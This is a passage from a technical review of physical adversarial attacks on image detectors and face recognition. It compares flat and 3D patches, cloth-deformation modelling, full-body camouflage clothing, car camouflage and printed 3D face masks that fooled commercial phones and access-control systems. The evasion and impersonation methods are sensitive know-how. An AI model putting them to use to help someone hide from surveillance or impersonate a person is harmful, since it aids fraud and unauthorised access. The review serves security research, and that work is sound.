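As the angle increases from 0 to 50 degrees, the near edge of the curved patch becomes 29% wider while its centre becomes 36% narrower. As in the mug example, rotating or scaling a flat picture cannot produce both changes at once.

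At 10 degrees from the front, the distortion is still mild. The centre narrows by 1.5%, the near edge widens by 13% and the far edge narrows by 16%. The main studies of 3D patches on bodies trained them within this range, where curvature makes the least difference.

Curvature can also help the attacker. Viewed from 90 degrees, a flat patch is invisible, but the curved one still shows 18% of its frontal width. An optimiser that trains on side views can use that strip.

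### The 3D logo against a flat patch

Wang and colleagues tested their logo on rendered people in front of 32,000 photographs and counted a success when the detector missed the person. Without a logo, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 each missed the person in 1% of the images. For every combination of letter and detector, they trained one logo on the front view and tested it from the front. They trained another on 21 views, at each degree from −10 to 10, and tested it on all of them.

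| Detector and letter | Front view only | 21 views |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, H | 86% | 88% |
| YOLOv3, H | 91% | 74% |
| YOLOv2, G | 79% | 67% |
| YOLOv3, G | 60% | 41% |

Adding views lowered the success rate in three of the four cases, by up to 19 points. In the fourth, the H against YOLOv2, the rate was slightly higher with 21 views than with one.

The choice of letter also had a large effect. Wang and colleagues trained G, O, C, X, T and H from the front and tested each on the 21 views, and the T did worst. They suspect that symmetry between the upper and lower halves of a letter helps the attack. However, a T has fewer strokes than an H, so the optimiser may simply have had less area to colour.

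The 40% success rate on the unseen third body also comes from training on only the front view and testing on the 21 views. A test on one held-out body can't show whether that person was unusually hard or easy to hide.

Wang and colleagues trained a logo on views within 10 degrees of the front, then tested it against YOLOv2 at every degree from −50 to 50. The success rate fell towards zero at the ends of this range. They attribute this to part of the logo disappearing from the image. The cylinder example suggests a second cause, since a patch of that size still has 64% of its width at 50 degrees and no part of it is behind the edge. The optimiser received no gradient from views beyond 10 degrees, so the logo wasn't optimised to work there. Training on a wider range would show which cause matters more, but Wang and colleagues didn't try this.

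For comparison, they made a flat patch with the method that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé published in 2019 for hiding people from YOLOv2. They masked the patch to the logo's outline and trained it with 2D shifts and rotations. Then they put it on the body in place of the logo and rendered both versions in the same way. The 3D logo, trained on the front view alone, beat the flat patch across the 21 views, and the flat patch failed even at 0 degrees.

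That failure at 0 degrees makes the comparison hard to interpret. The camera faces the body directly, so a change of viewpoint can't be the cause. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to distortion from laying the picture on the clothes. This is plausible, because the map stretches the picture to fit the body, and only the 3D logo was trained with this stretching.

But the flat patch also had disadvantages unrelated to curvature. It was trained without rendering, so its training included neither the renderer's evenly lit people nor the small cubes of colour that the renderer stores for each triangle. The renderer lost any fine detail that fell between those colours, whereas the search for the 3D logo kept only details that survived rendering. Wang and colleagues also note that the flat patch was sensitive to its position on the body.

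The test was also small, with 38 backgrounds instead of 32,000. Showing each from 21 views gives 798 combinations, but views one degree apart look almost the same, so the evidence is closer to 38 separate scenes. The lighting was the same in all of them.

A third patch would have answered most of this question. The researchers could have pasted a flat patch onto the chests of the same rendered people and optimised it there, using only 2D shifts, rotations and rescalings. This patch would have been trained on the renderer's people and lighting, but without the curvature. Comparing it with the 3D logo would have shown how much 3D geometry helps, and comparing it with the original flat patch would have shown how much training on the wrong kind of image hurts.

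### How much comes from size and training details

Maesumi and colleagues didn't test a flat patch, so their results can't show whether 3D training helps. The results do show how much the success rate depends on other choices. The team trained three patches of different shapes and tested them on bodies and backgrounds not used in training. Success again means that the detector missed the person, which happened in 1% of images of an ordinary body.

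| Detector | Patch | Triangles | Front view only | 21 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Letter G | 2,426 | 98% | 86% |
| YOLOv2 | Smiley face | 2,427 | 98% | 88% |
| YOLOv2 | Chest and thighs | 4,691 | 99% | 93% |
| Faster R-CNN | Letter G | 2,426 | 68% | 62% |
| Faster R-CNN | Smiley face | 2,427 | 51% | 47% |
| Faster R-CNN | Chest and thighs | 4,691 | 99% | 91% |

Against Faster R-CNN, the patch on the chest and thighs beat the letter G patch by 31 points from the front and by 29 points over the 21 views. All three patches had the same 3D training, so training can't explain this gap. The larger patch has nearly twice as many triangles, but it also reaches the thighs, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of position.

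The G and the smiley face have almost the same number of triangles, but the G did 17 points better against Faster R-CNN from the front, so shape or position must account for the difference. Against YOLOv2, every patch reached at least 98% from the front, so the patches could differ by at most 2 points.

The two studies also allow a rough check on how comparable results from different papers are. Both tested a letter G against YOLOv2 with a confidence threshold of 0.6. The logo hid the person in 79% of front views and 67% of the 21 views, and the cloak in 98% and 86%. Both attacks used 3D training, so the 19-point gap comes from other differences, such as the bodies, the renderer and the size of the letter. If a paper reports that its 3D-trained patch beats an earlier flat patch by 19 points, such differences could explain the entire gain.

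Smoothness is one of these details. Without a smoothness penalty, the cloak failed at unseen angles despite its 3D training. A comparison between a flat and a 3D patch is only fair if the penalty is tuned for each. Otherwise, one patch may perform better because of its penalty rather than its geometry.

Camera distance also affects how well a patch works. Maesumi and colleagues trained a patch on the chest and thighs with the camera 2.2 units away, then tested it at distances from 1.4 to 3.0. The body looks roughly twice as tall at 1.4 as at 3.0. The success rate dropped considerably when the camera moved closer or further away. They then trained a new patch with a random distance for every batch of images. Its success rate dropped much less across the range, and was higher than the first patch's even at 2.2 units.

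Random rescaling needs no 3D model, and flat-patch training has included it since the toaster sticker. A 3D patch trained without it could easily fool the classifier less often than a flat one once the camera moves closer.

### Cloth that bends

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) provide the cleanest comparison in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*. They wanted a pattern that keeps hiding the wearer while the shirt wrinkles, so they measured how a real shirt deforms and optimised the pattern under similar deformations instead of using a 3D body.

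They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it, which gave them 40 short videos with 2,003 frames. In each frame, software located the corners of the squares, up to 8 × 16 of them. By matching the corners between two frames, the researchers could see how far each part of the shirt had moved. They described the movement with a thin plate spline, a formula that bends a picture smoothly so that chosen points land where they should:

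$$\Delta(x, y) = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 y + \sum_{i} c_i\, U(d_i), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

Here $\Delta$ is the horizontal movement of the pixel at $(x, y)$, and $d_i$ is its distance from checkerboard corner $i$. A second formula of the same form gives the vertical movement. The terms with $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ shift, stretch or slant the entire picture. The sum adds local bends around the corners, and its coefficients $c_i$ come from the measured movements. During training, the optimiser applied many of these splines to the pattern before passing it to the detector.

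The experiment compared three patterns of the same size. One was the flat patch by Thys and colleagues, retrained on the same video frames. The other two used the researchers' own training method, one without the spline and one with it. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and still found a second person in ordinary clothes. The researchers tested the patterns by inserting them digitally into videos, and then printed them on white T-shirts.

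| Detector and test | Earlier flat patch | New method without cloth bending | New method with cloth bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, digital | 24% | 48% | 74% |
| Faster R-CNN, digital | 22% | 34% | 61% |
| YOLOv2, printed shirt | 18% | 37% | 57% |
| Faster R-CNN, printed shirt | 14% | 26% | 47% |

Allowing for cloth bending adds 26 and 27 points in the digital tests and 20 and 21 points on the printed shirts. All three patterns were the same size, so size can't explain the gain. This is the best available evidence that accounting for how a surface deforms during training makes a patch stronger.

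The middle column shows that the new method beat the earlier flat patch by 12 to 24 points even without modelling how cloth bends. This version included a perspective transformation, changes of brightness and blur, and a formula for how colours change when printed on a shirt, which the researchers fitted to 960 colour samples. A flat patch on a printed shirt could therefore have a success rate of 18% or 37% against YOLOv2, depending on how carefully someone trained it. Comparing a 3D patch only with the weaker flat patch will make its advantage look about twice as large as it should.

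The gain from the spline also depends on what the wearer does and where. Against YOLOv2, the spline raised the success rate from 27% to 53% when the wearer crouched and from 52% to 63% when the wearer ran on the spot. Crouching presumably folds a shirt a lot, so the large gain in that pose fits the idea that the spline helps particularly with bending. When the wearer sat down, the success rate rose only from 26% to 32%, probably because the body hid much of the pattern. It rose from 69% to 73% in an office with many objects and people, and from 51% to 54% at a busy crossroads.

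Even so, the shirt worked well only up to 20 degrees from the front and up to 4 metres away, and its success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees. The logo and the cloak also lost their effect at larger angles. Modelling the cloth made the pattern more reliable from the front but did not make it work from the side.

A simpler method simulates creases without measuring any cloth. In *DAP* (2023), a flat patch for T-shirts, the program picks a random point on the patch and a direction for the crease. It then moves each pixel along that direction by a set distance times a factor

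$$m = 1 - \frac{d^2}{w^2 + h^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the pixel to the line of the crease, and $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the patch. On a patch of 300 × 400 pixels, a pixel on the line moves the full distance. A pixel 50 pixels away moves 99% of it, and one 250 pixels away still moves 75%. The result is a gentle distortion of the whole patch, much broader than a real wrinkle. It costs almost nothing to compute, but the checkerboard method captures far more of what cloth actually does.

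None of these shirt patterns needed a mesh or a differentiable renderer. The experiment supports training on realistic deformations, and 3D models are only one way to obtain them. Comparing a 3D body directly with a 2D spline, using patterns of equal size, would show whether the extra work of 3D modelling is worthwhile when the camera stays near the front.

### Patterns that cover every side

A pattern on the chest cannot hide someone from a camera behind them, however well it works on a curved surface. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) therefore covered an entire T-shirt and a pair of trousers with a pattern called AdvCaT. They report that these clothes evade several detectors from multiple angles, while patches on the front of a shirt work only from a narrow range.

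This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of 3D training, because the covered area differs as well as the training method. Hu and colleagues mention an earlier design that separates these two factors by repeating a flat pattern all over the clothes, so that some copy faces the camera from any direction. It works from many angles without 3D modelling, but the clothes look very conspicuous.

The 3D model helped mainly with making the clothes look ordinary. AdvCaT imitates a camouflage print made of a few fixed colours. Each colour $i$ has a set of control points $b_{ij}$ scattered over the texture, and the probability that the texel at position $x$ takes colour $k$ is

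$$p_k = \frac{w_k}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \sum_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - b_{ij}\|}{\alpha}\right)$$

Suppose there are only two colours with one control point each, at distances of 2 and 4 from a texel, and $\alpha$ is 2. The weights are $e^{-1} = 0.37$ and $e^{-2} = 0.14$, so the texel has a 73% probability of taking the nearer colour. The optimiser changes the shapes of the coloured areas by moving the control points. This gives it less freedom than choosing any colour for each texel, but the pattern makes up for this by covering a much larger area.

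Simulating how a whole garment moves is harder than simulating how one patch bends, because the garment's texture has seams. Warping the texture directly would make colours from the back appear on the sleeves.

Hu and colleagues solved this with a second flat layout, in which neighbouring points on the shirt stay next to each other. For each visible point, the program finds the matching position in this layout, shifts it slightly, maps it back to the original texture and reads the colour there. The clothes can then shift and stretch during training, and a tailor can still cut the finished pieces from printed fabric.

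Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, went further and simulated the cloth of a shirt and trousers on a walking figure, adding a rigid hat. They placed the camera 4 metres away, in any compass direction and 40 to 70 degrees above the horizontal. From 60 degrees above, the front of a shirt appears at half its height, because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half, while a flat surface on top of the head keeps 87% of its depth. A hat is therefore useful against high cameras.

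Their loss covers a whole walk instead of one frame. If $L(x_t)$ is the detector's confidence in frame $t$, that frame has the weight

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\gamma L(x_t))}{\sum_k \exp(\gamma L(x_k))}$$

with $\gamma = 2$. In a walk of two frames with confidences of 0.9 and 0.3, the first gets 77% of the weight. The optimiser thus concentrates on the moments when the wearer is most visible to the detector. Zhou and colleagues report more stable concealment than with earlier adversarial clothing. Since they changed the loss, the cloth simulation and the covered area together, the result supports the complete outfit rather than any single part of it.

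Cars raise the same problem of coverage on a larger scale. Hull and colleagues list several attacks that camouflage a vehicle's body instead of adding a sticker, including FCA, which covers an Audi e-Tron; DTA, which uses EOT on a Tesla Model 3; ACTIVE, which uses triplanar projection to suit more complex shapes; and RAUCA. If one of them beats a flat patch, the larger area may be the main reason.

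Camouflage that covers much of an object and is trained in 3D can still fail from some sides. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared car camouflages in the driving simulator CARLA from 36 compass directions, at elevation angles of 0 to 50 degrees and distances of 5 to 40 metres. An attack succeeded if it pushed the detector's confidence in the car below 50%. Most of the earlier camouflages worked well from the front, the rear and above, but much less well from a low position at the side. The researchers attribute this partly to uncamouflaged surfaces visible from there, and partly to optimisers that concentrate the useful part of the pattern on compact areas such as the front and rear.

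To spread the pattern more evenly, they hide random blocks of the texture at each training step, which forces the optimiser to use the remaining areas. When the camera looks at the left side of the car, the right side receives no gradient from the detector, but the smoothness penalty still acts on it and would gradually erase its pattern. To prevent this, their program freezes every texel the camera can't see. This problem hardly affected the logo and the cloak because nearly all of the patch stayed in view within 10 degrees of the front.

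The paper's own camouflage lost the least effectiveness when viewed from the side. The paper says that flat patches on vehicles fail easily when the viewpoint changes, but its simulator tests compare only camouflages with each other, so they don't measure how much a change of viewpoint weakens flat patches.

Flat patches can also hide a car from a detector at many angles if the pattern changes with the camera position. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues attached several flat screens to a car, trained a separate set of patches for each camera position, and switched to the matching set when the camera moved. YOLOv2 failed to detect the car in up to 90% of video frames from a wide range of angles. When patches made for one model of car were shown on another, it failed in up to 71% of frames.

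Each pattern has to work from only one direction, which avoids the hardest part of the task, making a single printed pattern work from all of them. The screens are expensive and obvious, and the car would need a way to locate the camera. Hoory and colleagues switched the patches manually instead. Still, the result shows that a flat patch on a large curved object can succeed when it faces the camera and is suited to the viewing angle.

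### Flat patches under realistic geometry and light

A flat object has no curvature for a 3D model to capture. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) tested flat patches on 14,651 traffic signs in real street photographs. They inserted the patches digitally but adjusted each one to the sign's angle and lighting.

For the angle, they located four points on the outline of the sign and calculated the perspective transformation that fits a flat picture to them. For the light, they replaced every colour value $P$ in the patch by

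$$P' = \alpha P + \beta$$

They set $\beta$ to the 20th percentile of the sign's colour values, and $\alpha$ to the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If the 80th percentile is 0.55 and the 20th is 0.15, then $\alpha$ is 0.40 and $\beta$ is 0.15. White in the patch changes from 1 to 0.55 and black from 0 to 0.15, so a bright pattern on a shaded sign turns dull.

A test of the method used 44 pairs of photographs of real signs, with and without a printed patch. The average error in the position of the corners was 1.13 with the perspective transformation and 1.72 with the usual flat treatment, which only shifts and rescales the patch. The flat treatment is therefore less accurate even on a flat sign.

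They then compared the realistic test with a common simplified one, which places a clean drawing of a sign at a random spot in a photograph and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. An attack succeeded if the detector recognised a sign without the patch but missed or misclassified it with the patch. The table covers three ordinary detectors, and each cell gives the success rate in the simplified test, then in the realistic test.

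| Size of patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73% → 39% | 89% → 39% | 57% → 28% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88% → 56% | 91% → 53% | 73% → 38% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 100% → 82% | 100% → 86% | 96% → 84% |

The simplified test overstated the success of every patch, by up to 50 percentage points. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less of a threat than people had assumed, and that attacks fail on most signs. That holds for the smallest patch, but the largest fooled all three detectors on more than 80% of the signs in this version of the test, although it covers much of a sign and would be easy to notice.

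Patch size had a strong effect even without 3D training. Against Faster R-CNN in the realistic test, doubling the area added 17 points, and doubling it again added another 26. This is another reason to be careful when comparing a small flat patch with a pattern that covers half a body or an entire car.

When Hingun and colleagues left out the adjustment for light, the success rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 points for Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the geometry had a smaller effect. Geometry probably matters more on a chest or a car door than on a flat sign, but light also falls unevenly on a curved surface. The logo and cloak studies modelled the shape of the body in detail but used very simple lighting, apart from random changes of brightness and contrast. They may therefore have left out the part of realism that weakens a patch most.

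Random changes during training make a patch more robust only if they resemble what weakens it. Hingun and colleagues also tried adding random colour changes or noise while training their flat patches. In a version of the test with 100 classes of sign, the share of signs that Faster R-CNN missed with the smallest patch stayed between 15% and 16%.

One of their side experiments may help explain why the flat patch failed in the logo study. They made some patches on clean drawings and others on real photographs, then tested both on the realistic signs against three detectors they had trained to resist patches. Against one detector, patches made on photographs succeeded on 17.7% of the signs and patches made on drawings on 12.2%. Against another, the rates were 5.1% and 2.7%, and against the third, both were below 1%. The signs were flat in every case, so the lower rates for drawings came from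 training on the wrong kind of image. A flat patch trained without a renderer may lose effectiveness in the same way when it is tested on rendered images.

### When a flat patch is the better choice

An attacker can make a flat patch without a mesh, a UV map or a guess about the object's shape. The toaster sticker can go on any table, while the cloak fits only one body type and someone has to select triangles for the logo for each new person. A flat patch is also ready to use once it comes out of an ordinary printer, whereas AdvCaT has to be printed on fabric and sewn by a tailor.

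Whether a flat patch is enough depends on the surface. People could hide from YOLOv2 by holding up a piece of cardboard with the patch from Thys and colleagues, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that the same kind of patch worked in only 18% of frames on a T-shirt. For a traffic sign or a poster, a perspective transformation captures the geometry completely, and the effort is better spent on light and colour. For a shirt that a camera sees mostly from the front, 40 short videos of a checkerboard were enough to triple the success rate of the earlier flat patch. A full 3D model is most useful when one fixed pattern has to work from many sides, as on a car or a complete outfit, but only if the training includes those sides.

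## Does the effect survive printing, real light and real cameras?

Patterns optimised in a renderer can still work on a real object, but usually less well. Clothes optimised on a 3D model and printed hid people from a detector in about 75% of photographs, compared with about 90% of simulated images. Printed 3D face patches got past commercial phones and access-control systems in about half of the attempts. When researchers put flat stickers on traffic signs in front of four production cars, 28 of 30 combinations failed.

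How much such a result says about the real world depends on how far the test departs from the conditions of the search. There are four levels of evidence:

- Same renderer: the test images come from the program that the search used. The logo and the cloak belong here because their papers never printed them, and so do the 200 whole-surface textures against Inception-v3.
- Different renderer: another program draws the finished object, as when Xiao and colleagues moved their altered shapes to Mitsuba.
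- Laboratory object: researchers make the object, photograph it and run a network of their own choice on the photographs. The printed turtle and baseball and the adversarial T-shirt are at this level.
- Deployed system: the object faces a product with its own software and network, and often its own camera. The flat toaster sticker had some effect on one such product, a phone app.

### What the renderer leaves out

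A renderer shows each texel in exactly the colour the attacker chose, but printing changes the colours. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) compared a patch file with a photograph of the patch on ordinary paper and found that the printed colours were less saturated. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) found that printed patches were about 30 levels darker on average, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. One patch that worked in digital images failed in print until the researchers blurred it slightly and subtracted 30 from every colour value during optimisation.

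Uniform darkening does little harm to the patch. Two texels that differ by 100 levels still differ by 100 after both darken by 30, and only the darkest colours merge into black. Losing saturation does more harm. If ink pulls each channel 30% of the way towards the average of the three, a red of (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) becomes (0.75, 0.19, 0.26), and the difference between its red and green values shrinks from 0.8 to 0.56.

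*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that flat patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66 when inserted digitally, but only to 0.90 when attached as printed stickers, so less than a quarter of the effect survived. The paper also reports that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, but this is a poor measure of the size of the errors if it counts pixels that differ by only one colour level.

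Attackers can favour printable colours, fit a formula to printed samples or vary the colours at random during the search. None of these fully closes the gap. The adversarial T-shirt used such a formula, yet its success rate against YOLOv2 was 17 points lower in print than in digital tests. A stronger pattern can also help, but people notice it more easily. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), Faster R-CNN still detected two printed stop signs with small changes and had trouble only with a third, heavily altered one. Some simulations do not model the printer at all, including the one in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022), which renders patched faces under different views and lights.

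Gloss is harder to handle because a shiny surface adds a reflection of the lamp that hardly depends on the texel's colour, whereas matte shading only multiplies each texel by a brightness. In the linear model $I = Mx + b$, this highlight belongs to $b$. If two neighbouring texels appear at 0.8 and 0.2 and a highlight adds 0.4, the first reaches 1.2, which the camera records as 1.0, and the second reaches 0.6, so their contrast falls from 0.6 to 0.4. With a highlight of 0.8, both are recorded as white and the pattern disappears at that spot. A ray-tracing renderer can include highlights, but the attacker then has to guess how shiny the finished object will be. Matte paper or cotton avoids most of the problem. The studies of printed 3D patterns do not measure separately how far gloss weakens the attack.

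Shadows also reduce contrast. If the ambient light is 0.3 and a lamp adds 0.7, a texel in the shadow of an arm gets 0.3 instead of 1.0, and all colour differences in the shaded part shrink to 30% of their original size. Coloured light changes the hues. Evening sun that halves the blue channel turns a light blue of (0.5, 0.6, 0.9) into a greenish grey of (0.5, 0.6, 0.45). The usual remedy is to vary the light at random. *AdvSerial* randomises the number, type, position, direction and strength of the lamps for each rendered sequence. Random light helps only if it resembles real light, and *Breaking the Illusion* reports that digital tests at different brightness levels did not reproduce what the researchers had observed with printed patches.

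The camera then changes the image further. According to *ISPCloak* (2026), the sensor's raw signal contains shot noise, which depends on the amount of light, and read noise, which does not. Shot noise grows with the square root of the number of photons, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons fluctuates by about 1% and one that collects 100 by about 10%. A chip called the image signal processor then turns the raw signal into a picture through a series of non-linear steps. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) points out that these steps are trade secrets and provide no gradients.

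Some attackers therefore include a differentiable imitation of the chip in the search. *ISPCloak* names two examples, Camera-Agnostic Patch and ProjAttacker. However, a pattern fitted to one camera may work only on that camera. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) deliberately designed attacks with this limit. They produced the chosen wrong label more than 90% of the time through the targeted processor or lens and left other cameras with the same classifier unaffected. A pattern for an unknown camera has to work through many kinds of processing, so it can't be tailored as closely to any one of them.

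Motion blurs the pattern. An arm swinging at 2 metres per second moves 4 cm during a 1/50-second exposure, and details smaller than that smear together. Folds hide parts of the pattern and bring others next to each other. *AdvSerial* moves its garment by linear blend skinning, which moves each vertex by a weighted average of the movements of nearby bones. This bends a sleeve at the elbow but does not make loose cloth hang and crease. The T-shirt researchers measured real cloth, which raised the success rate of their printed pattern by about 20 percentage points.

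The real object never quite matches its 3D model. A shirt may hang 2 cm lower than it does on the mesh, or a sticker may sit at a slight angle. Random shifts during the search keep the pattern effective despite such errors, but they rule out details that work only in one exact position. The fit can be much closer for a face patch, because the attacker can build the mesh from a photograph of the person who will wear it.

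### Optimising the pattern inside the lit scene

Researchers often optimise a patch on stored pictures and then place it in a simulator, where the light and the material change its appearance. *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that such patches stop fooling the network, but it gives only one example and no failure rate. Better evidence comes from the earlier experiment with flat screens in CARLA, where a pattern had little effect unless it was optimised using the simulator's own images.

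Their software, UNDREAM, combines Unreal Engine 5, which draws realistic scenes but provides no gradients, with Mitsuba, which does provide them but cannot easily simulate moving objects or weather. For each frame of an Unreal scene, UNDREAM reads the positions of the camera and the object and builds a matching scene for Mitsuba. The two programs use different axes and units, and a mistake in the conversion would send gradients to the wrong texels. The researchers can check the match by rendering the object in plain white.

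The search then runs in a loop. Unreal draws the object with its current texture, the network makes predictions from these images, and the computer calculates the loss and its gradient for each pixel. Mitsuba uses this to calculate the gradient for the texture, and UNDREAM puts the updated texture on the object in Unreal. As in the straight-through method, the realistic program produces the image and a substitute provides the derivative, but here the substitute is a full 3D renderer, so the object can have any shape.

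Phute, Hull and colleagues show a sphere, a bin, a car and an umbrella in a park and a city, under sunny, cloudy, dark and rainy conditions. They attacked DETR, a transformer-based detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, using two standard methods, PGD and Auto-PGD. PGD takes gradient steps and clips the total change to a fixed limit, and Auto-PGD also adjusts the step size. Before the attack, the detector's accuracy and mean average precision were both 100%.

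| Limit on the change | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, Auto-PGD | Precision, PGD | Precision, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.0% | 33.0% | 45.3% | 40.2% |
| 100 | 31.6% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 32.8% |
| 200 | 23.8% | 20.0% | 29.5% | 19.8% |
| 255 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 14.3% | 15.8% |

The limit appears to be the most each colour value can change on a scale of 0 to 255, so the last row allows any colour. The lowest precision is 6.9% in the paper's text but 14.3% in its table.

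Although the method uses two renderers, Unreal draws the images both during the search and in the test, so this is evidence from the same renderer. The results come from the scenes supplied with the software, and the paper reports no test on new ones. A side view of the finished sphere showed that only the part that had faced the camera had changed much. The table has no row for textures optimised outside the scene, so it can't show how much the scene's own light contributed to the result.

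### Printed clothes under a surveillance camera

*AdvSerial* shows what happens when a texture optimised on a 3D garment becomes real clothing. The texture covers about 85% of the body, so this is much closer to a whole-surface texture than to a patch. The target is a detector connected to a camera on a pole, which films the same person for many frames. A pattern that fails in every tenth frame would be of little use there, so the search rewards unbroken runs of missed detections. Each frame $t$ gets a score

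$$\hat{S}_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\beta(\tau - O_t)\big)$$

where $O_t$ is the detector's confidence, $\tau$ is its threshold, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the score changes around the threshold. The score is close to 1 if the detector misses the person. The loss over $T$ frames is

$$L = 1 - \frac{\sum_t w_t \hat{S}_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \alpha^{T-t}\Big(1 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \prod_{j=i}^{t-1} \hat{S}_j\Big)$$

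The products in the weight stay near 1 only while the attack succeeds on every frame in a run. Take three frames with $\alpha = \lambda = 1$. If the detector misses the person twice and then finds them, the weights are 1, 2 and 3, and the loss is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. If it finds the person first and then misses them twice, the weights are 1, 1 and 2, and the loss is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The attack fails once in each case, but the loss is twice as large when the failure follows a run of successes. In simulation, this loss alone raised the success rate from 82.8% to 85.4%, and adding better seams and moving poses raised it to 89.9%.

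The researchers printed the clothes and filmed people with a Hikvision surveillance camera, placed 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. The people were 5 to 30 metres away in most tests. An attack counted as a success if YOLOv5n, a small version of the detector, gave the person a confidence of at most 0.5, the wrong label or a badly placed box. The attack succeeded in 392 of 525 images, or 75%. The average confidence fell from 84% to 39%.

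For the same detector, the success rate therefore dropped by about 15 points between simulation and reality. The paper's conclusion instead compares 89.71% in simulation with 74.8% in reality, but the first figure is for YOLOv2 and the second is for YOLOv5. The 89.71% may not come from simulation either, because all the percentages in the YOLOv2 comparison correspond to whole numbers of images out of the 525 real photographs, whereas the simulated test set had 3,696 images.

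The effect depended on how the wearer moved. The detector found a person in the printed clothes in 9% of frames when they stood still, 16% when they ran, 29% when they swung their arms and 36% when they walked. The paper attributes the higher rates to large movements, which hide parts of the pattern and expose uncovered parts of the body. That doesn't explain why the detector found people much less often when they ran than when they walked. With only ten videos, that difference may come from the particular recordings.

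The gap between simulation and reality is clearer from behind. In simulated tests at different camera angles, the clothes succeeded in at least 95% of frames from the rear. In real tests at 3 metres, the clothes made for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 had success rates close to zero at a few rear angles. The clothes made for YOLOv5 kept a success rate above 80% from the front and sides but also got weaker at some rear angles.

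The paper also tested the clothes in PADetBench, a separate simulated benchmark that uses a different renderer. The virtual camera looked down at 60 degrees from 8 to 12 metres away, in eight compass directions. The table shows how often the detector missed the person when the clothes had the texture optimised on YOLOv5.

| Weather | Without the pattern | With the pattern | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
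| Sunny day | 5.6% | 34.6% | 29 points |
| Clear night | 30.6% | 66.7% | 36 points |
| Hard rain | 6.9% | 27.8% | 21 points |
| Fog | 26.4% | 69.4% | 43 points |
| Fog and rain | 13.9% | 68.1% | 54 points |

The high failure rate at night is partly due to the detector itself, which missed 31% of people who wore no pattern. The paper suggests that reflections weaken the pattern in sunshine, but it did not test this separately. In all five kinds of weather, the pattern did worse in the second simulator than on the printed clothes. A second renderer can therefore be a harder test than reality, particularly when it also uses a steeper camera angle.

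The study used a commercial camera, but the researchers ran the detectors themselves, using networks trained on a public dataset, so the clothes count as laboratory objects.

### Printed patches on real faces

The attack in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* comes closest to a bounded 3D patch at the highest level of evidence. Its goal was to make a system accept the wearer as a chosen other person. A face recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers. The similarity of two photographs with the lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between these lists:

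$$J = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

$u \cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $|u|$ is the square root of $u \cdot u$. If $J$ exceeds a threshold, the system treats the two photographs as showing the same person. The attacker changes the patch's shape and colours until $J$ is high between the rendered face and the victim's photograph.

Moving thousands of vertices separately produced spikes and surfaces that cut through themselves. The researchers therefore used a statistical face model that builds a face by adjusting an average face with 224 numbers: 80 for identity, 64 for expression and 80 for colour. The search changes only these numbers, so the patch always looks like part of a plausible face. The search starts from the victim's features but keeps the attacker's head pose, which helps the patch fit the attacker.

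The physical test used 50 pairs of attacker and victim. The researchers photographed each attacker under natural light, computed a patch for the eyes and nose, printed it in resin on a Stratasys J850 Prime and stuck it to the attacker's face. Three commercial recognition services then rated the attacker's similarity to the victim at 82%, 84% and 75% on average, up from 22%, 9% and 24% without the patch. The paper does not report how many of the 50 pairs would have passed as the same person.

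Phones and door systems also check whether a real face is in front of them. The two phones in the study had depth cameras, and the two access-control systems had both depth and infrared cameras. Unlike a flat print, the printed mesh has the relief of a nose and brow, which shows up in a depth image. Four commercial services that specialise in such checks accepted 41 to 48 of the 50 patched faces.

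The researchers tested all 50 pairs on one of the four devices. The patch exceeded the match threshold for 33 pairs, and 23 of these also passed the check for a real face. The researchers tried ten pairs on each of the other three devices and succeeded with 6, 7 and 3, but ten pairs per device are too few to rank the devices. Overall, 39 of the 80 attempts succeeded.

The size of the drop from simulation to reality is unknown, because the paper gives no success rate for the same target in both settings. In digital tests, a patch of this shape fooled one of the commercial services in 82% to 89% of cases, but the paper reports only the average similarity for the printed version.

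These results show that a printed 3D patch can fool a product even when the attacker has never had access to its network, but the conditions were favourable. A person who unlocks a phone stands close to it and looks straight at the camera. The patch also covers the part of the face that matters most, and the researchers made it to fit one wearer. A patch on a mug or a jacket has to work from more angles and distances, and the rest of the object also affects the classification.

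### Stickers on signs in front of production cars

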